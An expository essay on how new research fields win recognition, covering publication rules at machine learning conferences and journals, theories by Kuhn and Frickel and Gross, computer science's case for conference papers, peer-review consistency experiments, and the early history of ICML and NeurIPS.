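# How New Research Fields Gain Recognition Through Conferences, Journals and Publication Rules

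## Journals, conferences and workshops, and how a new field gains recognition

Researchers share their findings through venues such as journals, conferences, workshops, preprint servers and online forums. People who start a new field usually found their own venues and write rules for what counts as a publication there. They do this partly to catch each other's mistakes and partly because researchers outside the field, universities and funders control jobs and grants, and look at where a person has published. Computer scientists went through this process in the second half of the twentieth century, followed by researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data), then several groups within and around machine learning, and most recently people in AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A venue can win acceptance without catching mistakes, and vice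 versa.

### What each kind of venue provides

The journal is the oldest model. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, started *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Mabe, in *Scholarly Publishing*, identifies four functions it had that journals still have: registering who found something first, spreading the news, peer review and keeping a permanent record. The Society's Council reviewed contributions and approved only some for print, which Mabe calls the first recorded, if primitive, instance of peer review. In modern peer review, which became routine much later, an editor or organiser instead sends a manuscript to other specialists, who report on its faults and recommend for or against publication.

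Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Changes in the value chain*, give nearly the same list under the names registration, awareness, certification and archiving. They also follow Alan Gross, a scholar of scientific rhetoric, in describing peer review as a negotiation over how large a claim an article may make. A larger claim gives the article higher status but is harder to negotiate. The journal's reputation strongly affects the negotiation.

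A single journal used to do all four jobs. Newer kinds of venue do some of them and leave the rest.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. Machine learning researchers mostly use arXiv, a free online archive. Posting registers a result and reaches an audience within days, but does not certify the work. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) accepts that authors want the "date-stamp" of a public preprint, and treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when judging whether a submission is new. For the 2026 conference, reviewers generally treated work that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous and did not hold it against a submission. Older preprints counted as prior work, so a preprint can defeat another group's claim to have been first even if it was never peer reviewed.

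A workshop is a small meeting that usually lasts one day and is often held alongside a large conference. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes workshops as informal places to discuss unfinished work and form communities, and says that good ones have helped a subfield settle what its common problems are. It asks organisers to find enough reviewers for three reports on each paper, and suggests a quick review, with one month between submission and decision. The host conference's workshop chairs decide which workshops run, and this matters more to a new field than how papers are reviewed. They judge each proposal on its importance, freshness and relevance to the wider community, and give no credit for having run the same workshop before. A young field that meets this way has access to the host conference's audience but must compete for its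 place again every year.

In most disciplines, researchers give talks at conferences, and the talks don't count as publications. Computer science conferences also publish full papers in collected proceedings, and researchers in the field count these papers as publications. The three most prestigious general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Reviewers judge each conference's submissions in one batch after a single deadline, and many readers treat the acceptance rate as a sign of quality. This schedule leaves authors little room to improve a paper during review. At NeurIPS, they may respond to reviewers but may not submit a revised version before the decision. NeurIPS also limits the main text to nine pages.

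Journals have no such deadline. According to the *Information for Authors* of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a chief editor screens each paper and passes it to an action editor, who picks three reviewers and makes the decision. The journal has no nine-page limit, but the editors warn that papers of more than 35 pages take longer and may not get reviewers. An editor who rejects a paper can encourage the authors to change it and send it back. Many journals make this a formal decision called revise and resubmit.

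One body can review a paper and another can publish it. In computational linguistics, authors can submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system with regular deadlines, and revise it there. They then commit the paper and its reviews to a particular conference or workshop, whose chairs decide whether to accept it.

### Archival and non-archival: the path of one paper

An archival venue publishes the permanent record of a work, so the authors may not publish the same work again elsewhere. A non-archival venue presents or posts a paper but leaves the authors free to publish it later. The distinction has little to do with whether the text survives, since a non-archival paper may stay online for decades on OpenReview, the website that many machine learning conferences use to handle submissions and reviews.

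Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a doctoral student has worked out which internal parts of a small language model carry out addition. She has tested only one model and is unsure how far the result extends. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invites papers that explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings, with a deadline of 8 May for a meeting in Seoul in July. The workshop is non-archival and welcomes work at any stage, so she submits a short paper and also posts a preprint. Neither step prevents her from formally publishing the work later. She could also have a fuller version under review at NeurIPS at the same time, because the conference's handbook permits simultaneous submission to non-archival workshops. However, Zamzmi and colleagues rule out workshop papers that have already appeared at a machine learning conference,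 so she could not publish the work at a conference first and then present it at a NeurIPS workshop.

Next she repeats the experiment on several larger models and writes a full paper for an archival conference. The ICML 2026 call for papers forbids submissions that are identical or substantially similar to anything already published, accepted or under review at another conference or journal. It exempts work from workshops without published proceedings, so her workshop paper doesn't prevent her from submitting. Her preprint may stay online under her own name, even though reviewing is double-blind (authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities). She must not advertise it as an ICML submission during review. If she chooses NeurIPS instead, NeurIPS instructs reviewers who remember the workshop paper not to mention it.

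An author who submits a paper to NeurIPS may not send it to another archival venue until she receives a decision or withdraws it. She also may not split it into two very similar papers in the hope that one is accepted. NeurIPS calls this "thin slicing" and may reject both. After a rejection, she may submit the paper elsewhere. If she accepts the offer to make the rejected paper public, it still counts as rejected.

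An accepted paper goes into the proceedings and becomes archival, so it generally can't be submitted to another archival venue. Conferences differ on whether an author must also present the work in person. ICML made attendance optional in 2026, so an author can publish there without attending, while NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's acceptance if nobody registers and presents it in person.

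The journal is the last step, and here the rules differ a good deal:

- JMLR considers papers that have already appeared at a workshop or conference, provided that the authors say so, attach the earlier paper and extend it "in a substantive way". New theoretical results might be enough, or an entirely new application. Adding the proofs that the conference version left out is not, and neither are small variations on the old experiments. The reviewers decide. The paper must not be under review anywhere else in the meantime.
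- DMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, from a journal on data for machine learning, puts a number on it: at least 30% additional content.
- *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) refuses. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* excludes expanded conference papers and any reuse of text, figures or results from an archival, peer-reviewed publication. Work from declared non-archival workshops and preprint servers is welcome.

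In July, the student could have submitted her workshop paper directly to TMLR instead of to a conference, though she may not have realized she had that choice. Once her paper is in a conference's proceedings, only a journal with a rule like JMLR's will accept a longer version, and that version will need a new result, such as a theory that predicts which models learn to add in this way.

*The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, by Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, describes a scheme under which recent JMLR papers, and TMLR papers that the editors have singled out with a certification, can also be presented at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Each conference has room for 150 of these papers. Nobody reviews them again, and they do not enter the proceedings. Extensions of earlier conference papers are ineligible, including the student's JMLR article.

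### Legitimacy, prestige and rigour

Legitimacy is acceptance by people outside a field that its work is proper research. Prestige is the credit that researchers and their employers attach to publishing in a given venue. Rigour is how well a venue's procedures catch errors and unsupported claims. People confuse the three because they often occur together and because prestige is much easier to observe than rigour.

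TMLR's editors have tried to separate rigour from prestige by rule. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* makes the main test whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. Where it does not, the authors can run more experiments or narrow their claims, which makes the negotiation Gross describes part of the journal's policy. The second test is whether some readers would be interested and could follow the paper, and a reviewer who is unsure about the interest should assume it is there. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". Certifications then bring prestige back, and TMLR uses conferences as the standard, describing its highest award as the equivalent of a best paper award at a top conference. A strict criterion does not show whether TMLR's reviewers catch more errors than other reviewers do.

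A paper at NeurIPS can make a career, but the conference's prestige doesn't show how closely anyone read a particular paper. Its own handbook describes weaknesses in the checking. In past years, a small number of reviewers gamed the system for bidding on papers to review, and the organisers now threaten penalties for collusion between authors and reviewers. The handbook also reports many cases of hallucinated citations, which are references made up by a language model. Reviewers don't have to open the supplementary material, which can include the data and code. The organisers do take care over reviewing. They require a checklist on reproducibility and ethics, and they run randomised experiments on their own review process, which few venues do.

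A field can lack legitimacy even when everything else about it looks healthy. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn describes schools that survived in growing isolation from professional science, such as astrology, once an integral part of astronomy. Such a school could run a strictly refereed journal, and its members could compete hard for space in it, without convincing any university department that their work was legitimate research. Papers at an ICML workshop are in nearly the opposite position. Hardly anyone doubts that they are research, but a hiring committee will probably give them little weight.

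### Kuhn: the journal as a sign

Kuhn's one-sentence remark about journals depends on a longer argument about how a field becomes a science. A paradigm, in Kuhn's usage, is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is new enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Before it has a paradigm, a field consists of competing schools. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views about electricity as there were important experimenters. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. One school thought electricity was a fluid, and its attempts to bottle it led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for the theory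 that eventually united the field. Some time between 1740 and 1780, electricians began to take their foundations for granted, and they increasingly wrote articles for each other instead of books for the educated public.

This change ties paradigms to journals, because an article can skip first principles only if its readers already share them. Kuhn observes that specialist journals, specialists' societies and the claim to a place in the curriculum "have usually been associated with a group's first reception of a single paradigm". The word "associated" doesn't specify which comes first, but his argument does. Agreement on an achievement turns a group of interested people into a profession, and the journal is a sign that this has happened. Kuhn keeps the same order in his later writing. A specialty such as molecular biology forms where two older ones overlap, then gradually acquires its own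 journals, society and university departments. Someone who took this view would expect little from founding a journal early, because publishing rival schools together would not settle their disagreements.

Kuhn excludes fields like medicine, technology and law from the claim because they exist mainly to meet a need in society, and such fields arguably include much of computer science and AI safety. He also restricts it to a period of about a century and a half, up to the recent point when the "paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". The second limit weakens the claim more, because once a journal is worth having for its own sake, people who agree on very little have a reason to start one, and an observer can infer much less from its existence.

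Some founders have started a journal before their field was recognized. Asterisk's *What do Works in Progress and Social Text have in common?* describes how George Sarton, a Belgian chemist, fled his home during the First World War carrying copies of *Isis*, a journal he had recently founded. He was still trying to win for the history of science the standing that the history of politics or art already had. The field later became established, and *Isis* is still one of its main journals. This single case does not refute a claim about what usually happens, and Kuhn was describing natural sciences, which the history of science is not.

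### Frickel and Gross: the conference as a means

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat new ideas much as other sociologists treat protest movements. Their article "A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (2005) asks which social conditions make such a movement likely to emerge, gain adherents, win prestige and become stable. A movement, for them, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. It is political in the sense that its success would shift posts, attention and money from some people to others. Two sources quote the theory's four propositions: Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), from a blog on the philosophy of social science, and Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety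 organisation. In paraphrase:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when scholars of high status have complaints about the main tendencies in their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and intellectual prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments are the examples.
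4. Its success depends on how well members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Here venues are a cause of a field's recognition. Under the third proposition, a conference matters because people meet there, even if it publishes nothing. This is also a reason to hold a workshop inside a large conference, where thousands of possible recruits are in the same building, rather than a separate meeting for people who are already convinced. The other three propositions apply to venues less directly. Having well-known organisers shows that the complaint comes from respected people, proceedings help members get jobs if employers count them, and a meeting's name and call for papers are part of the framing.

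In the interview, Frickel explained the outlook behind this, calling the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". Frickel said that a good idea is necessary but insufficient, and that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. Frickel's example was the American debate on climate change, in which the deniers organised first and benefited from it for a time. This makes the theory awkward to use as a recipe, because the deniers were wrong and organising still helped them. The propositions are about whether a movement emerges and succeeds, not whether its claims are sound, so at most they can predict legitimacy and prestige.

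The evidence for Frickel and Gross's propositions is also thin. They drew them from case studies, including some of failed movements, and offered them as a starting point. Nine years later, Frickel told Muehlhauser that other scholars had mostly added elements to the theory and had not challenged it. He said that case studies are not designed to produce general knowledge, and that comparative work was still needed to learn whether movements arise in the same way in different disciplines and whether some institutions nurture them better than others. The theory also risks being circular, because it treats intellectual prestige both as a resource that helps a movement succeed and as part of success itself.

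The blog Understanding Society objects to Frickel and Gross's use of the word "theory". It argues that they offer some generalisations about conditions that help or hinder a movement, but say little about the mechanisms through which those conditions act. Frickel and Gross insist that a proper account must specify the mechanisms, but they mostly only sketch them. The blog takes its standard from Charles Tilly, a sociologist of protest, who argued that episodes of conflict vary too much for common conditions to explain them, and that the explanation lies in the smaller processes that recur across episodes.

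The objection has force when the condition is "has a conference". A conference might help a new field by letting its members recruit, or by giving them publications that employers count. It might also do nothing, because the field had already won acceptance and the conference was one of the results, as Kuhn would expect. The third proposition fits all of these explanations about equally well, but the evidence for each would differ. If conferences help through recruitment, newcomers should start arriving before outsiders change their minds. If they help through publications, the effect should depend heavily on whether the venue is archival and whether departments accept its proceedings. If the conference is only a result of acceptance, jobs and grants should come before it.

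## How conference papers came to count in computer science

A conference's publications can help a new field only if universities give credit for them, which computer scientists could not take for granted. Committees that decide on promotion or tenure (a permanent post) often include people from other disciplines. *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science* (Freyne, Coyle and colleagues, 2010) explains that most of those disciplines give conference papers little credit, and that committees comparing candidates across disciplines often left these papers out. A productive computer scientist could therefore appear to have published very little.

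### The 1999 memo

Three American computer science professors, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman, wrote the best-known reply, the Computing Research Association's memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. The association represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, and its board approved the memo in August 1999.

The memo begins with the computer scientist Fred Brooks's observation that any discovery about nature is a contribution, however small, but anyone can write a new program, so computer scientists must show that theirs is better than what existed before. Experimental researchers do this by building an artifact, such as a chip or a piece of software, and measuring how it performs. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman argued that conferences suit this work better than journals. A conference paper appeared in about seven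 months, against one to two years for a journal article, and its authors presented it to their peers. It also received four or five reviews, while a journal article usually received two or three. They conceded that conferences had strict page limits and left authors little time to polish. The argument mattered less to theorists, who often extended their conference papers into journal articles.

The number of reviews was probably the most persuasive point for a chemist, because chemists also judge a venue by its refereeing. But the number doesn't measure how carefully the referees wrote their reports. A journal's referees can also ask for changes and then check them. The memo took its figures from a 1994 book on the careers of experimental computer scientists and offered no new evidence about the quality of reviewing.

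Patterson, Snyder and Ullman preferred letters from people who knew the work and had tried the artifact themselves, including competitors, users and researchers in industry. They did not want committees to count conference papers in place of journal articles. They regarded any publication as indirect evidence, since important papers sometimes appear in minor venues and minor papers in important ones. They were also wary of download counts, because a popular program may contain no new idea.

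Departments could use the memo as an outside authority. At the dean's request, Florida State University's computer science department wrote a guide for people reading its promotion files, and it attached the memo. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes the memo to support that department's promotion criteria. A chair who cited the memo could show that the standard came from the discipline and had not been invented to help a particular candidate. The memo was not binding, though, and these two cases don't show how many candidates it helped.

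### Do selective conferences match journals?

Chen and Konstan (2010), in *Conference Paper Selectivity and Impact*, tested the claim with citations. From the digital library of the ACM (the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society), they took 14,017 full papers from 600 conferences and 10,277 journal articles, published between 1970 and 2005. Within two years of publication, conference papers averaged 2.15 citations and journal articles 1.53. Over four years, journal articles averaged more, at 4.03 against 3.16, so part of the conferences' early lead came from being cited sooner. The most selective conferences kept their lead over the longer periods.

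Papers at more selective conferences were cited much more often. Conferences that accepted under 20% of submissions averaged as many as 3.5 citations per paper. Those that accepted over 55% averaged less than half a citation per paper, and about three quarters of their papers received none. Journal papers were cited about as often as papers at conferences with an acceptance rate of around 30%.

Papers from more selective conferences may be cited more because strict reviewers filter out weak papers, or because a low acceptance rate acts as a signal, so that authors send their best work there and readers look there first. To separate these explanations, Chen and Konstan compared the same fraction of every conference's submissions. If a conference received 300 papers and accepted 90, they kept only the 30 that were later cited most, a tenth of the submissions. This favored the less selective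 conferences, because their papers were chosen using later citations. Papers from the more selective conferences still had more citations, so filtering could not be the whole explanation. The method can't show whether better submissions or more attentive readers made the difference.

The trend reversed among the most selective conferences. The best papers from conferences that accepted 10–15% of submissions received fewer citations than the best from those that accepted 15–20%, possibly because very strict committees reject work that would have been influential. Chen and Konstan note that Patterson, who had helped write the 1999 memo, and others suspected that highly selective conferences preferred incremental work.

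Freyne and colleagues considered a conference's acceptance rate a weak guide to how often its papers were cited. They counted Google Scholar citations to 8,764 papers published around 2000 to 2003 in 15 conferences and 15 journals in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The leading conferences matched journals in the middle of the standard ranking, but not the best journals. The correlation between a conference's rejection rate and its citations was 0.54. AAAI, the main American conference on artificial intelligence, and ECAI, its European counterpart, were about equally selective, but AAAI scored 20 on their citation measure and ECAI scored 7.

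The disagreement with Chen and Konstan is mostly about wording. Their straight-line fit explained about a quarter of the variation between conferences, a correlation of roughly 0.5. Acceptance rates are useful for telling a very strict conference from a very lax one, but they are little help in choosing between two that accept 20% and 25% of submissions.

*Conferences vs. journals in computer science* (Vrettas and Sanderson, 2015) had the largest sample, with 195,513 conference papers and 108,600 journal papers from 2007 to 2011. It also compared venues of similar standing, using grades from Australian academics. The table shows the average citations for papers of at least five pages.

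| Grade | Journals | Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| A* (highest) | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| A | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| C (lowest) | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Papers at the top conferences were cited more than papers in the top journals, but lower-graded conferences did worse than journals of the same grade. Only 45 of the 630 conferences were in the top grade. Vrettas and Sanderson advised computer scientists to defend those 45 as places to publish finished work and to treat the rest as useful meetings, as researchers in other fields do. I would put little weight on the exact gap between 9.5 and 7.0. The grades were based partly on reputation, and some earlier studies reached opposite conclusions because they used different citation databases.

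### What citations can show about rigour

A citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning, whether to build on its result, criticise it or list it in a survey. If a venue's name attracts readers, as Chen and Konstan's results suggest, citations also partly measure prestige. They cannot show whether reviewers caught a paper's errors.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, compared reviewers' scores with citations. After seven years, the scores of the 414 accepted papers had practically no correlation with their citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, but reviewers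 were clearly better at spotting papers that would have little influence than at picking out the influential ones. These results don't show whether reviewers were good at spotting mistakes, because a paper's influence doesn't depend only on how careful it is.

The number of serious errors people find after publication would be a more direct measure of rigour, but it is hard to obtain for machine learning conferences. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing a "Refutations and Critiques" track, points out that these conferences have no official way to challenge a flawed paper and correct the record.

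### Two committees, the same papers

People who treat a low acceptance rate as a sign of quality assume that a competent committee would pick roughly the same papers if it started again. Cortes and Lawrence tested this in 2014. They selected about 10% of the 1,678 NeurIPS submissions at random, split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge the selected papers. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the remaining 43, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

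"About half" was a rough estimate because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would keep between 38% and a little over 60% of them.

The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers that two committees each reviewed. The reviewers didn't know that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Although submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, the process had not become visibly noisier.

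By a rough estimate from these figures, a paper in the 2021 experiment had a 23% chance of acceptance by a given committee before anyone reviewed it. That chance rose to 49% if the other committee accepted the paper and fell to 15% if the other committee rejected it. An acceptance is therefore informative, but a hiring committee that compares a candidate with a single NeurIPS paper to one with a single rejection is relying on a good deal of luck. The luck averages out over a long career, but Cortes and Lawrence warned that counting papers from top conferences is most unreliable for young researchers, who have few papers.

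Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, about cases where the committees had differed. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. Counting decisions that the chairs had marked as open to change as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. A rejection just below the threshold is therefore almost no evidence that the paper is worse than one just above it.

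In other cases, which bear more directly on rigour, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The survey covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, so nobody knows how common this was. But a paper with a wrong proof could be accepted at one of the most selective conferences in the field, depending on which committee reviewed it.

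Accepting fewer papers would not have made the decisions more consistent. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists. Chairs consider a paper's breadth of interest as well as its scores when they make these choices, which may explain some of the difference, but the most prestigious category was still the most arbitrary. The experiment may somewhat overstate the disagreement, because some authors answered the reviews carefully only for the copy that was doing better.

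Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to reviewers' opinions. After correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, they found that about half of the variation in scores came from views that the paper's other reviewers did not share. They did not conclude that conferences should maximize agreement. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere. This matters for a new field, whose papers may look odd to most reviewers.

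A smaller experiment found more agreement between committees. *PART 1*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the European Symposium on Algorithms set up two committees of 12 members for its practical track in 2018 and had both review all 51 submissions. According to the University of Freiburg's page on the experiment, each committee accepted 11 papers and together they accepted 15, so they agreed on seven, or 64% of each committee's list. With so few papers, the higher agreement could easily be chance, though a small track with a shared idea of good work might also be easier to judge.

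None of this shows that journals do better. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an old study in which psychologists resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them. Three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for serious flaws in method.

Nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS since 2021, but two studies from late 2026 estimate the noise in ICLR's reviewing from its public ratings. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses final scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, and finds no reliable trend over those years. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 NeurIPS result, it somewhat overstated how consistent the committees had been.

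*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion and found that acceptance decisions had become less consistent. In its simulations, fresh reviewers would have kept 56% of the accepted list in 2023 but only 47% for the 2027 conference. A paper in the top tenth faced a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and one in four for 2027. Most of the latest drop came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

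The two results are compatible because reviewers move towards each other during discussion, which hides some of their initial disagreement. They don't necessarily move closer to the right answer. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during discussion. However, Arbuzov and colleagues base their figures on simulations, and ask ICLR to run a real second committee.

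### Deadlines, and conference papers in journals

Some computer scientists thought the discipline had been wrong to argue for the importance of conference papers. In 2009 Moshe Vardi, then editor of *Communications of the ACM*, argued that conference reviewing was not good enough for the weight it carried. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in the same magazine that computer science should "grow up" and publish in journals. Vrettas and Sanderson summarise the argument as being that deadlines and page limits would not affect quality there. Critics worried that researchers submitted work when a deadline arrived rather than when it was ready, and divided it to fit a yearly cycle. Fortnow also thought that selective committees favoured safe, technical papers, and that conferences should go back to bringing people together. Defenders of conferences answered that journals were far too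 slow, and Vardi accepted that journals needed to change as well.

The Computing Research Association also moved away from counting publications. In *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion*, Wright (2015) announced an association memo by Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider that asked departments to distinguish quality from quantity. Researchers in a department that follows this advice have less reason to submit something at every deadline.

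Many conferences kept their selection process and turned their proceedings into journals. In 2017 the ACM began a series of such journals, the *Proceedings of the ACM*, with a separate journal for each area. A paper accepted for POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, now appears as an article in *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages*, and its authors still present it at the meeting. Major conferences on databases and software engineering have since joined the series. The ACM started it partly because publishing in conferences put computer scientists at a disadvantage when they competed with people from other disciplines for awards and promotion. Eighteen years after the 1999 memo, some evaluators still counted only journals, and publishing conference papers in journals was easier than persuading those evaluators to count proceedings.

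The change was partly in name, but it also addressed some of Fortnow's complaint. Reviewers for these journals can require changes and check them before final acceptance, and several of the conferences have more than one deadline a year. Revision also makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret. A venue that helps authors fix their papers may accept more of them than a venue with the same standards that rejects every flawed paper after one reading.

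In 2025, computer scientists were still explaining how their work should be evaluated. The Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) lists software, datasets and benchmarks among the ways to share research, and advises that promotion files describe the standards of the candidate's subdiscipline. Later that year, the association published *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025) to help promotion committees, department chairs and junior researchers who have to explain their contributions to others.

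## Machine learning: from workshops to conferences, and the journal split of 2001

While computer scientists were persuading universities to count conference papers, two groups of researchers were building the conferences that machine learning now relies on. One group wrote programs that worked out rules from examples, and its 1980 workshop grew into ICML. The other studied neural networks, systems of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Its invitation-only meetings led to NIPS, which was renamed NeurIPS in 2018. By 2001, leading members of both groups sat on the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning*, and that year forty board members publicly resigned.

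### From an invited workshop to ICML

In July 1980, Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell ran a workshop on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, while Carbonell and Mitchell were still assistant professors. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) recalled that by then there seemed to be enough work to justify a meeting. Tom Dietterich, who attended as Michalski's student, remembered about thirty people and "probably thirty completely different talks". Some speakers were modelling human thought, while Mitchell had a program that learned to solve calculus problems. Ross Quinlan gave a first talk on ID3, a program that learned to predict the result of a simple chess endgame by building a decision tree, a branching series of questions about each position. Mitchell and Dietterich both thought this was the most interesting talk.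 By 2010, decision trees were among the most widely used methods in commercial machine learning.

Dietterich later told Mitchell in a podcast interview, *Machine Learning*, that in those days researchers assumed every learning problem had one right answer, usually a logical formula. If a program found a different formula that fitted the examples equally well, they thought it had failed. They did not routinely hold back some examples as a test set to check whether a program had learned something general. Shortly before the workshop, Dietterich had published what he considered the first attempt to compare several learning programs on much the same task, working through the algorithms by hand.

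The organisers chose who attended the first four workshops, held in 1980, 1983, 1985 and 1987. This kept newcomers out, but let the organisers invite people who would probably never have submitted a paper. For the 1985 workshop at Skytop, Pennsylvania, Mitchell invited the theoretical computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who had just proposed a mathematical definition of successful learning. Under this definition, an algorithm succeeds if it has a high probability of producing an approximately correct answer from a manageable amount of data. Dietterich found the talk puzzling at first, but now dates the start of statistical machine learning to Valiant's paper.

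The field was growing too fast for its meetings to remain invitation-only. Fayyad, Laird and Irani (1989) report in *The Fifth International Conference on Machine Learning* that the organisers responded by opening the fifth meeting to anyone who wanted to attend and introducing full review of papers. The meeting took place at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor from 12 to 14 June 1988.

The name took longer to settle. The dblp page *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)*, part of an online index of computer science publications, lists the titles and publishers of the proceedings from 1988 on.

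| Years | Name on the proceedings | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Conference | Morgan Kaufmann |
| 1989 | Workshop | Morgan Kaufmann |
| 1990 | Conference | Morgan Kaufmann |
| 1991–1992 | Workshop | Morgan Kaufmann |
| 1993–2002 | Conference | Morgan Kaufmann |
| 2003 | Conference | AAAI Press |
| 2004–2009 | Conference | ACM |
| 2010–2012 | Conference | Omnipress |
| 2013 onwards | Conference | JMLR's proceedings series, later PMLR |

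The International Machine Learning Society's *Previous ICML Conferences* labels every meeting up to 1992 a workshop, including those in 1988 and 1990, which were called conferences at the time. By that list, the first conference was in 1993. But the change that mattered to researchers without connections came in 1988, when they no longer needed an invitation. The organisers called the 1989 meeting a workshop again, so they can't have thought that the series depended on being called a conference.

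The publishers don't seem to have mattered much either. ICML's proceedings passed from a commercial publisher to two professional societies, then to a printing company and finally to a series that machine learning researchers ran. ICML still became one of the three most prestigious conferences in the field, which suggests that its standing came from the people who submitted and reviewed papers.

### From Snowbird to NIPS

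The neural network researchers began with a worse reputation. In *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an electrical engineer at Caltech, recalls that in the early 1980s nobody would admit to working in AI because it "had promised much and delivered little". In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a model of a neural network that could compute, and Abu-Mostafa organised a workshop at Caltech for 75 participants to discuss it. After a few more small gatherings, Caltech's Demetri Psaltis and Bell Labs hosted about 150 scientists in 1986.

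Fesenmaier places the 1986 meeting in Santa Barbara, but Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, places that year's main invitation-only meeting on neural networks in Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah. Other accounts say that researchers first proposed NIPS at Snowbird. Either there were two meetings or someone has misremembered the location. The Snowbird meetings continued, and The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, a memoir by a neuroscientist who attended in 1988, recalls intense discussions that continued on the chair lifts. The guests included Hopfield, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Terrence Sejnowski. NIPS grew out of these meetings but was open to anyone.

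Abu-Mostafa and Ed Posner, also of Caltech, organised the first NIPS in Denver in November 1987. In Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, Abu-Mostafa recalls that Posner had good connections in the Information Theory Group of the IEEE, a large engineering society, and that the group sponsored the conference. This is why the name contains "Information Processing" and not "Computation". The organisers also appointed liaisons to the Society for Neuroscience and the American Physical Society. These arrangements gave a field with a doubtful reputation some of the standing of established ones and helped it reach possible recruits, as Frickel and Gross would expect.

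Abu-Mostafa was in charge of selecting papers and was strict. He wanted to reject a paper by another organiser, but Posner overruled him, telling him "you can't go through life like this". Abu-Mostafa also insisted that posters, which authors display on boards and explain to whoever stops to look, should have the same status as talks. To convince people, he presented his only paper as a poster. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* lists 90 papers from the first conference. The American Institute of Physics published them in an 871-page volume, *Neural information processing systems*, edited by Anderson (1988).

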